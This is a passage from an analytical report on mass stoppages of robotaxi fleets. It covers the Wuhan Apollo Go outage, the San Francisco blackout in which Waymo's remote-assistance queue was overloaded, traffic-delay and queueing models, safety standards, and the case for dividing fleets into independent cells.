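The total delay grows with the square of the time the car stands there, because a longer blockage delays more vehicles and delays each of them for longer. The 20-minute blockage delays other drivers by a total of about 90 vehicle-hours. The two-hour blockage lasts six times as long and causes about 36 times the delay, or 3,200 vehicle-hours.

When several cars stop on the same road, their positions matter more than their number. Two taxis a kilometre apart in the same lane reduce the flow little more than one does, because traffic that can get past the first can get past the second. Two side by side leave 17% of the capacity, and three side by side close the road. If each car follows its own stopping rule, that rule doesn't factor in where the others have stopped.

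Such clusters can easily form by chance. If 20 cars stop at random points along 50 km of one carriageway, the chance that at least two end up within 100 metres of each other is just over 50%. If they also choose their lanes at random, the chance that at least two stop that close together in different lanes is about 40%. Real robotaxis gather around busy destinations, which makes clusters more likely, but if they tended to use the left lane, they would be less likely to block different lanes.

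San Francisco had a small version of this in August 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists it among stops that obstructed traffic or emergency crews. Koopman and Widen report that the stranding was attributed to a concert elsewhere in the area that overloaded the mobile network. Smith describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the city's later power cut, when some had to move before others could. He suggests that this is hard to manage if a company treats every car as independent.

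When many cars stop across a city, each one also waits longer to be cleared. Suppose ten crews are available and each needs 20 minutes to reach and clear a car. A single stopped car is cleared in 20 minutes. With 100 cars, each crew has ten to clear, so the last cars wait three hours and 20 minutes and the average wait is 110 minutes. Together, the 100 cars spend 550 times as long in the road as the single car. If each stood alone on a separate road like the one in the example, the total delay to other traffic would be about 3,850 times that of a single stop.

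Given these assumptions about crews, the delay figure is an upper estimate, because many cars will stop on quieter streets, traffic thins out during the night, and some drivers would take another route. But detours help only if other roads are open, and in Wuhan cars stopped on two ring roads and at least two bridges. The example also leaves out how congestion slows the crews.

The American percentages may overstate the loss too. *Incident Capacity Reduction on Four-lane Freeways Using Real World Data* (2015) found that four-lane roads kept 70%, 36% and 17% of their capacity with one, two and three lanes blocked, compared with 58%, 25% and 13% in the manual from which FHWA takes its figures. In the measured data, the second blocked lane removes slightly more capacity than the first.

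A risk assessment for one car multiplies the probability that the car stops in its lane by the harm the stop would cause. The estimate of harm normally assumes that traffic can get past and that help will come soon. Those assumptions are reasonable for one stopped car but wrong when 100 stop at once. A fleet can therefore create an unacceptable risk even when every car follows a rule that its designers correctly judged acceptable for a single stop.

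### What safety standards require of the assessment

Most car safety standards cover one vehicle and one hazard at a time. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, defines harm as physical injury to people and concentrates on malfunctions. Koopman and Widen point out that it doesn't explicitly require analysts to examine how the risks from separate hazards relate or to add them up. A stop that works as designed isn't a malfunction, so an analysis using the standard's main method could miss it. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers harm from incomplete specifications and so suits the stopping rule better, but it too mostly assumes that losses come from crashes.

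UL 4600 is broader. The developer must write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Under the standard's scope statement (UL, 2023), the assessment must cover possible communication failures and any services outside the vehicle that affect its safety, such as cloud-based route planning. If the Wuhan cars depended on the back end for safety, a safety case that treated them as self-contained would be incomplete.

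The standard does not forbid stopping in a lane. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the conditions the car can handle but still has to consider unexpected snow. The developer argues that the car can stop in its lane and that snow is rare enough there for the extra risk to be acceptable. This argument depends on how often it snows, which does not show how many cars would stop at the same time. One snowstorm could stop the whole fleet, and each stop would then do more harm than if one car had stopped alone.

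A developer could address this by assessing the fleet as a whole. Under UL 4600, the developer can define the assessed "item" as a team of vehicles, provided that this does not make any one vehicle less safe, or as a single vehicle within a team. Koopman and Widen report that the standard highly recommends adding up the item's total risk. That total will include a mass stop only if the developer identified one as a possible event. Whoever writes the safety case also decides what level of risk counts as safe, so two companies could follow the standard and reach different conclusions about the same stopping rule. UL 4600 is an American standard, and there is no public evidence that Apollo Go had to meet it in Wuhan.

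Koopman and Widen propose closing these gaps by redefining risk and loss. Their definition of risk covers patterns of losses, including losses that occur together, and their definition of loss includes harm to the public, such as blocked emergency vehicles. A loss would count regardless of who was to blame, so a company could not dismiss rear-end collisions as the other drivers' fault. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* takes a similar approach to permits. It proposes judging operators on unplanned stops, vehicle retrievals and obstruction of emergency crews, as well as collisions.

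Koopman and Widen also suggest limits on robotaxi behaviour, such as keeping robotaxis off a road where another one is already stuck. That rule would have prevented some clusters in North Beach, but in an outage like Wuhan's, a disconnected car could not get the positions of stopped cars from the back end. It would have to detect them with its own sensors, receive their positions directly by radio, or follow a stored rule to leave the fast road before stopping.

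## Shared human support: when every vehicle asks for help at once

Robotaxis also share remote human agents. One agent can support dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help in the same minute. If a single event makes hundreds of cars need help at once, the agents are overloaded and fall behind, even though nothing has broken. The best-documented case happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, just over three months before the Wuhan outage.

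### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can cross and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

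At a conference of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides, Waymo's representative declined to disclose how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, the company disclosed some of this information in a filing to the commission dated 30 January (Waymo, 2026).

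Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Signals began failing at about noon, but Waymo reported no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 15:00 it started calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power too. At about 17:00, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and agents took longer to respond. Waymo suspended rides at about 17:55 and resumed them the next day, except where the power was still off.

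Waymo has not explained why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. More signals may have failed, or traffic may have built up. Nightfall may also have lowered the confidence of the cars' software, since the sun sets there just before 17:00 in late December.

During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes during which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is nearly two stops per car and at least 53 hours of standing time in total. The real total must be higher, but Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, and its representatives declined to say at a city hearing on 2 March, according to the county transportation authority's summary (SFCTA, 2026). In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

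Waymo's robotaxis made more than 1,500 long stops, a figure that SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both incorrectly reported as the number of cars that stalled. Waymo also points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop happened at one of them, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no such stop.

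### How the queue grows

Suppose that 800 cars share 60 agents and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together the agents can answer

60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 requests a minute.

If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests, about 26 requests arrive every minute. On average 13 agents are busy, and there is no lasting queue.

Now suppose that a blackout makes each car ask again after only one minute of driving. All the agents are busy all the time, and the 800 cars share 120 answers a minute, so each car gets one every

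800 ÷ 120 ≈ 6.7 minutes.

In every 6.7 minutes, each car drives for one minute and spends the other 5.7 waiting for and receiving an answer, so about 85% of the cars are stopped at any moment.

| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Time each request takes, including the wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 26 | 0.5 minutes | 13 (2%) |
| 10 minutes | 76 | 0.5 minutes | 38 (5%) |
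| 5 minutes | 120 | 1.7 minutes | 200 (25%) |
| 2 minutes | 120 | 4.7 minutes | 560 (70%) |
| 1 minute | 120 | 5.7 minutes | 680 (85%) |

The lasting queue begins when the driving time falls below about 6.2 minutes. Above that, requests sometimes bunch together by chance, but the agents soon catch up. Demand nearly triples from the first row of the table to the second, yet passengers would not notice. More than three-quarters of the agents are idle on an ordinary day, so a manager judging by those days would be more likely to think the company had too many agents than too few.

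Hiring more agents is an expensive solution. In the one-minute case, doubling the team to 120 would still leave 70% of the cars stopped, and preventing the queue would take about 267 agents. Software that cut the rate of help requests by 90% would prevent the queue with the original 60 agents.

The order in which agents answer also matters. With 60 agents taking 30 seconds per request, one becomes free every half a second on average. If a car blocking a fire engine went to the front of the queue, an agent could take its request almost immediately, even with 680 cars stopped. In a first-come, first-served queue, it would wait more than five minutes behind those cars. But the company can only prioritize the car if it knows the car is blocking a fire engine.

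The example leaves out the effect of the stopped cars on traffic. Cars waiting at junctions create congestion, which can cause new requests. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause.

### Did Waymo have too few agents?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. KQED reported that the company employs 70, but keeping 70 on duty around the clock requires several times that many employees. Waymo has not published how many were on duty during the blackout.

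Waymo told Senator Markey, in a letter released with Interiano's, that the agents return to a general pool after each request. A blackout in San Francisco could therefore delay cars in other cities, although nobody has reported that this one did. With all 3,000 cars on the road and each request taking 30 seconds, 70 agents could keep up only if each car asked for help less than once every 21 minutes on average. Agents can also take only the kinds of request they are certified for, which makes the pool less flexible.

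On a normal day, according to the same letter, a car gets an answer within seconds on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. But at some dark traffic signals, the cars waited for an agent's confirmation, so slow answers left them stopped at the junction.

The published figures do not fully explain the backlog. Seven thousand crossings over 11 hours is fewer than 11 a minute. Even if all of them had happened within two hours and each had produced one request, the agents would have received about 58 requests a minute. If each request took 30 seconds to handle, about 29 agents could have kept up.

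Something else must have added to the load or reduced the capacity. Agents may have needed longer than 30 seconds to judge a crowded junction, or cars may have requested help several times at each one. Congestion could have caused many other requests. Only a small part of the worldwide team may have been free and certified to answer.

Smith's point about poorly managed queues would also fit. Writing before Waymo gave its explanation, he also suggested that the power cut might have disabled the mobile networks, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Neither possibility fits well with Waymo's account, in which most of the stopped cars drove on after a delay.

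A minute-by-minute count of requests and available agents would settle the question, but all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote agents to cars, although it had published the number of agents and the number of cars two weeks earlier.

### Blocked fire crews and a hotline on hold

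Emergency dispatchers also had trouble getting through to Waymo. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

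The fire department recorded three incidents in which Waymo cars hindered its work:

- At about 14:20, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 17:14 met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 17:28, and called again at 17:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
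- At about 17:40, a car blocked a unit on its way to a building fire near Grant Avenue, although the city had already sent operators two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called at 17:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

The substation incident happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain it. A single car in the wrong place was enough to cause it. In the other two cases, the overload probably made things worse, because staff could not quickly reach anyone who could move the car.

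Mayor Daniel Lurie relayed locations to Waymo himself. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), he texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the fire engine at 17:46 and sent five messages in three hours. At 20:24 she replied that all the locations were clear. The city had resorted to the same workaround in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

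According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed the hotline. The two services may depend on some of the same people. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a specialist Event Response Team that deals with police, passengers and collisions, and coordinates towing. One car blocking an ambulance could give that team several of these jobs at once.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to reach a depot or a parking space, often through the same dark junctions.

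These numbers are probably too low, because city staff put their other work ahead of record-keeping. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual. It recorded trouble with Waymo cars in only three incidents, but even a single 40-minute delay to an ambulance is serious.

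### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests by letting staff mark a region as having a blackout. This gives the cars more context, so they request confirmation less often. A second change alerts the company when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. On 20 December, nearly an hour passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of rides, so an early alert could have kept many cars off the road when the surge was at its worst.

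William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed a person's confirmation. That is probably true, but the confirmation exists to catch a car that has misjudged a junction. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that the cars don't need this check, because agents had confirmed an unknown number of the crossings. Even if no crossing went wrong, the true error rate could be as high as one in 2,300 (at 95% confidence).

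At the March hearing, Waymo also reported better staffing for major incidents, more training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. It would not say how many people it had added. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the supervisors that having agents in the Philippines had made no difference, and that the company adjusts the number of agents to match demand. That system fell behind in December, so without numbers his statement offers little reassurance.

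The blackout software addresses one cause of simultaneous requests. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block streets, damage mobile networks and increase emergency calls at once, and knowing that the traffic lights are off would solve only a small part of that.

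On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars caused another large jam among the crowds at the city's fireworks. More than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In the article, Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, says robotaxis travel in a line and all stop when the first one cannot determine how to proceed. Nobody has shown that a shortage of remote agents caused this jam, but clearing it required people at the scene.

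The CPUC does not appear to have published its own findings about the blackout, but new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) address some of the problems the blackout exposed. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. A quick answer helps only if the person answering can then move the car. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

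The DMV's new reporting rules would miss most of what happened in the blackout. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report each "immobilization" and whether several of their cars were immobilised at once. But the term covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive, in person or remotely, so a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for an agent, then drives on, does not count. The definition excludes over 96% of the 1,593 stops. The CPUC's two-minute definition covers them, but Waymo treats its regular reports to the commission as confidential.

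### How Wuhan differed

In San Francisco, many stops are known to have happened because cars were waiting for remote help. The first fault in Wuhan is unknown, but the places and times of the stops suggest that the cars stopped before any queue for help had formed.

Most of the San Francisco cars needed only an answer, so each could drive on as soon as an agent was free to give one. In Wuhan, staff had to clear the cars one at a time. San Francisco had about 16 times as many recorded stops, but Wuhan probably had more cars that someone had to fetch.

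In both events, the support staff clearly could not cope with so many requests. The failed calls in Wuhan may have had a technical cause, but an overload would have been likely even if every line had worked.

The number of calls depends partly on how quickly crews clear the road, because passengers who have only been promised help may call again. Suppose that 100 passengers each call for five minutes, then call again 15 minutes after hanging up if nobody has come. Those calls alone would keep an average of 25 agents busy until crews start getting people out.

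Remote driving might not have cleared the cars quickly, because a remote driver has to stay with one car until it is safe. Ten remote drivers taking five minutes per car would need 50 minutes to move 100 cars after the connection returned. The number of remote drivers on duty for Wuhan that evening does not appear to be public.

### Recovering cars that cannot move themselves

To reach a stranded car, a crew often has to get through the congestion the car has caused. On an elevated road, the only way in may be a slip road behind the queue. The crew also needs to know which car to go to first. If the operator has lost its live view of the fleet, it has to rely on calls from passengers and police.

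If a car cannot continue, Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts fastened, though they may get out if they choose. Its support staff are supposed to contact them when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. Passengers can usually walk away from a car stopped on a city street, but on a Wuhan ring road, police may have to slow or close a lane before anyone can safely open a door, and then drive the passengers to a safe place.

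Moving the car can also require help from the company. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a Waymo car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. When the support team is overloaded, firefighters standing next to the car may still have to wait to speak to someone. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the hearing that crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone.

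Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, KQED reported, while the city's records show at least four incidents in which responders moved cars. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63 retrievals. The total includes cars parked out of the way of traffic, but more than 60 retrievals in one evening is still a lot of work for crews who had to cross a city with a third of its power out.

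If clearing one car from a ring road occupies two police officers and a company driver for 40 minutes, including travel, 100 cars require 200 person-hours, two-thirds of them police time. Tow trucks would add to the total, and a city has a limited number available on a weekday night.

Cars that could have driven away can run out of battery if they wait too long. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that tow trucks removed several Waymo cars after the Fourth of July jam because their batteries had run out in the traffic. Cars also need somewhere to go, and during the blackout Waymo returned its cars to the depots in waves. A widely shared video showed robotaxis crowding the streets outside one depot.

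Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at the hearing that such incidents turn first responders into "default roadside assistance". Smith argues that first responders are in effect subsidising the companies. Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to remove stranded cars. The city has asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and to make companies test those plans with local agencies, including on the road. An exercise on an elevated expressway would show how long a crew needs to reach a car and move it, a figure that neither Waymo nor Baidu has published.

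## Does central control make automated transport fragile?

After the Wuhan outage, several commentators argued that a fleet run from a shared back end exposes a city to a kind of breakdown that human taxi drivers cannot cause. Feng gives the fullest version, which treats a thousand taxi drivers as a thousand independent nodes, because one driver's breakdown does not affect the others. Cars with the same core dependencies can all become roadblocks at once. The argument has five premises:

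1. Vehicles in one fleet share parts whose failure can stop many of them.
2. Those parts will sometimes fail.
3. Harm grows faster than the number of vehicles stopped at once.
4. Human drivers have no comparable shared part.
5. Operators do not contain such faults well enough.

Therefore, moving transport onto such fleets makes it more fragile.

"Fragile" here means prone to large, sudden failures. Transport can become more fragile even as its average safety improves. The argument that central control makes automated transport fragile is fairly strong for fleets as companies run them now. But it depends heavily on the claim that failures aren't contained, and companies could contain them without giving up central control.

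### Cars that drive themselves still share software

Feng expects on-board autonomy to prevent mass stops. This is plausible, since a car with its own sensors and computer does not need a server to steer. An October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the idea some support. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, although customers could not start new ones for hours. A robotaxi fleet that behaved the same way would finish its trips and then stop taking passengers.

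On-board autonomy removes the need for a live connection, but every car still runs its own copy of the same software. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the protective software on its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Each computer crashed because of the file on its own disk, and would have crashed even if CrowdStrike's servers had then gone offline. A faulty update could make a fleet of fully autonomous cars fail in the same way.

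### Backups make shared failures rarer

Spare servers and a second mobile connection might make a shared failure too rare to matter if a company adds enough of this redundancy, but they don't rule one out. The AWS component that failed in October 2025 had redundancy built in.

The fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it looks up the service's address. One AWS program regularly produces a new list of the servers behind that address. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate group of data centres, apply the lists. On 19 October one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied that list, another copy had applied a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up and deleted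 the old list for being out of date.

The address now led to no servers, and none of the three copies could repair it, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Three copies protect well against a crash in one of them, but this fault could occur only when two copies were working on the same address.

Redundancy prevents many outages, but no large provider has eliminated them. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) includes failures at Microsoft, AWS, Google, Verizon and Cloudflare. Mobile networks and power supplies fail too. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, reviewed internet disruptions in early 2026 and recorded a fault at Verizon Wireless, three collapses of Cuba's national grid and storms that cut connections in Portugal.

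A robotaxi company depends on several such services. If it needs five, and each has an outage long enough to stop cars once every five years, the company should expect about one mass stop a year.

### How fast the harm grows

Harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars once there are more cars than crews to clear them. If c crews each take t minutes to reach and clear a car, N stopped cars spend a total of about

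t × N × (N ÷ c + 1) ÷ 2

minutes in the road. With ten crews taking 20 minutes per car, ten cars spend 3.3 hours there in total, 100 cars spend 183 hours, and 1,000 cars spend 16,800 hours. Up to ten cars, the total is simply proportional to the number. Well above that, ten times as many cars cause nearly 100 times the total.

Stopped cars can also close a road by lining up across it. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled what would happen if an attacker disabled many cars simultaneously. In their model, two stopped cars in adjacent lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because no other car can pass between them. For a road of length L with m lanes and n stopped cars in each lane, their formula for the chance of a complete block is approximately

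nᵐ × (2 × 14 metres ÷ L)ᵐ⁻¹

as long as the chance is small. It grows with the square of the number of stopped cars on a two-lane road and with the cube on a three-lane road.

Suppose the stopped cars are spread at random over 200 km of three-lane carriageway (the length is a guess). The full formula gives a 0.07% chance that 100 cars completely block the road somewhere, and a 52% chance that 1,000 cars do.

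Critics can fairly reply that the Wuhan outage was far too small to paralyse a city, as Feng acknowledges. In simulations by Vivek and colleagues, Manhattan's street network breaks into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, while a hundred cars on the 200 km in the example amount to 0.17. Manhattan as a whole stays well connected with fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars.

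Local effects can still be severe. In one simulation, 2,500 stopped cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Emergency services also have little experience with failures of this size, since New York accident records show at most about 30 simultaneous accidents. The claim that harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars therefore holds when there are more than crews can handle, even if the city is far from gridlock, but not for a handful of cars on separate roads.

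### What human drivers share

Many human drivers also depend on one company's servers. On the evening of 27 November 2023, the app of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, failed across the country. Passengers could not book or pay, and drivers could not receive orders, according to *Didi Says App Glitch Was Software Issue, Not Cyberattack* (Lv, 2023). Visit Beijing's *Didi system glitch lasts 12 hours, with company apologizing for service breakdown* (2023) quotes a Beijing driver who could see that he had an order but not where the passenger was. It puts the lost business at more than 400 million yuan (about US$56 million), based on media reports. Some commuters complained that they had lost pay for arriving late, according to The Star's *Didi blames software for outage that shook Chinese commuters* (2023).

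Didi's failure affected far more people than the one in Wuhan, but its drivers could still drive. Pandaily's *DiDi App Crashed, Full Repair Pending* reports that some drivers lost their maps while carrying passengers. South China Morning Post's *Ride-hailing giant Didi Chuxing apologises for widespread service outage in China* mentions a passenger who paid through WeChat because her driver could not confirm the end of the ride in the app. Customers lost a service in both outages, but in Wuhan the cars also obstructed people who had never used Apollo Go.

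A platform can also cause a traffic jam with human drivers. Feng recounts that in August 2022 Didi offered free rides from Xidan, a shopping district in central Beijing, and thousands of cars converged and jammed the area. Feng notes that human drivers, unlike robotaxis, can ignore the platform's instructions, but this freedom did not prevent the jam because each driver had a good reason to go there.

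Blackouts and storms hold up human drivers too, so central control should be judged by how much disruption the robotaxis add. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (Goytia, 2025) quotes a resident who found five Waymo cars crowding an intersection during the San Francisco blackout. He said his ride-hailing driver "had to swerve through them to pick me up". This is one anecdote, but it shows a human driver getting through an intersection where robotaxis had stopped. A storm that flooded the streets would stop both, but one that only cut the mobile network would stop only vehicles that need it.

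Private cars are a more serious counterexample. Many connect to their manufacturer over the internet, and some receive software updates that way. Vivek and colleagues note that Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. They estimate that if an attacker disabled every car from one of these manufacturers at rush hour, there would be a more than 40% chance that New York City's road network would break up. With two manufacturers, the chance exceeds 95%. No robotaxi fleet yet makes up that large a share of a city's traffic.

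The premise about human drivers is therefore false as worded, but the things they share rarely stop a moving car. A private car normally keeps running when its manufacturer's server is down, so stopping thousands of them would take an attack or an exceptionally bad update.

### Benefits of central control

Central control lets a company withdraw its vehicles from a dangerous situation, which no authority can easily do with thousands of independent drivers. When Waymo recalled its cars during the blackout, most trips in progress finished before the cars returned to their depots or pulled over, according to Waymo's account in Goytia's article. A company can also change a rule for every car at once, as Waymo later did for dark traffic signals. Teaching thousands of human drivers the same rule would take far longer, and some would ignore it.

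When systems are uniform, a company can also apply what it learns from one failure to all of them. The address fault affected only one AWS region, Northern Virginia, but AWS turned off the faulty automation worldwide until engineers could correct it.

Repairs can be very fast, but recovery is often slow. CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were safe, but those that had already crashed could not simply download the correction. Someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire explains. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online on 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A stranded robotaxi that needs a person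 to check it is in a similar position, so a fast central repair mainly protects the cars that have not failed yet.

Restoring a service for everyone at once can also overload it. AWS repaired DynamoDB's address in just over two and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then tried to renew contact with all of them, but there were so many servers that renewals expired before it could finish. It kept adding new attempts to its queue and made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

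The largest claimed benefit is fewer crashes. Gasgoo reports that Apollo Go drove about 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of 136 million km a year. If Robin Li's claim of a tenfold safety advantage holds for fatal crashes, and human drivers cause one death per 100 million km (an assumed round figure), human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that annual distance and the robotaxis about 0.14. The fleet would then save between one and two lives a year. An annual outage like Wuhan's, which had no reported injuries, would fall far short of cancelling that benefit.

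Li's claim needs better evidence than a speech, and Gasgoo gives no data to support it. Even if it is correct, the comparison changes as the fleet grows, because the safety benefit grows in proportion to the number of cars, while the harm of a mass stop may grow with the square of that number. Suppose it does, and the benefit is 100 times the expected harm when 1,000 cars share a back end. With 10,000 cars on the same back end, the benefit would be ten times the harm, and with 100,000 the two would be equal. If the company instead gave every 1,000 cars a separate back end, the expected harm would also grow in proportion to the number of cars, and the ratio would stay at 100.

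### Dividing a fleet into cells

Containment means designing a fleet to limit how many vehicles one fault can stop. The most direct method is to divide the fleet into cells, each with its own servers and connections, so that a server failure stops only the cars in one cell.

Suppose that the harm of a stop equals the square of the number of cars that stop. A single block of 1,000 cars that fails once a year causes

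1,000² = 1,000,000

units of harm a year. Ten independent cells of 100 cars, each failing once a year, cause

10 × 100² = 100,000.

The city has ten times as many incidents but a tenth of the expected harm. The result is almost the same in the crew example, where ten separate stops of 100 cars leave cars in the road for about 1,830 car-hours in total, or 11% of the 16,800 car-hours for one stop of 1,000.

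The benefit of dividing a fleet into cells depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of cars that stop at once. If harm is proportional to that number, cells do not reduce it, because the same number of cars stop each year. If it grows with the cube, as the chance of a blocked three-lane road does, ten cells reduce it to a hundredth. Making cells smaller also stops helping below a certain size. A city with ten crews gains little from dividing cells of ten cars into cells of five, since it can already send a crew to every stopped car.

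Smaller cells may be less reliable, because the company has more separate systems to maintain. But if harm grows with the square of an outage's size, dividing the fleet into ten cells would still reduce total harm as long as each cell failed less than ten times as often as the single block.

How the company assigns cars to cells also matters. If each cell covers one district, a failed server strands all 100 cars in the same few streets. If the company spreads each cell's cars across the city, they stop further apart and are less likely to block a road together. This does not help against a fault in a local map or phone mast, which affects whichever cars are nearby.

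### A hidden layer shared by every cell

The calculation assumes that the cells fail independently, which is hard to arrange. In June 2025 a bad automated update disrupted Google's cloud. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, reports that the outage also affected Cloudflare, because one of Cloudflare's core services stored its data with Google in some regions. A customer using each company as a backup for the other might have lost parts of both.

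The monitoring company Datadog ran its systems across several regions and cloud providers, but lost machines in all of them in March 2023. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) traces the failure to a security patch that restarted the same networking component on machines in different places at the same time. The affected machines all ran Ubuntu 22.04, which a list of regions and providers would not have revealed.

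Suppose each of the ten cells still fails once a year, but some of those failures come from a layer all the cells share and stop all 1,000 cars together. This is the beta-factor model applied to cells instead of cars. The table gives the expected harm as a percentage of the harm from a single block of 1,000 cars that fails once a year.

| Share of each cell's failures that come from the hidden layer | Average time between stops of all 1,000 cars | Expected harm if it grows with the square | Expected harm if it grows with the cube |
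|---|---|---|---|
| None | No such stops | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 years | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 10 years | 19% | 11% |
| 50% | 2 years | 55% | 51% |
| 100% | 1 year | 100% | 100% |

At 10%, the hidden layer nearly doubles the harm in the square case and multiplies it by 11 in the cube case. The company might not notice for years, because over five years it would expect about 45 single-cell failures, each of which would seem to show that the cells work, and would have a 61% chance of seeing no fleet-wide stop.

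Separate communication networks have the same weakness. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing a city's connected cars among 20 networks, each serving 5% of them. If an attacker disabled one network, the chance of citywide fragmentation would be below 10%. That protection disappears if the networks rely on one login service or rent space on the same masts.

### Staged releases and local fallback

A staged release limits how many vehicles a software fault can affect by sending new software to a few of them first. Engineers watch those vehicles for a while, then either send the software to a larger group or withdraw it. A fault that stops cars immediately would stop perhaps ten of them instead of a thousand.

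CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike classed the July 2024 file as configuration data, not software, and released it without these stages.

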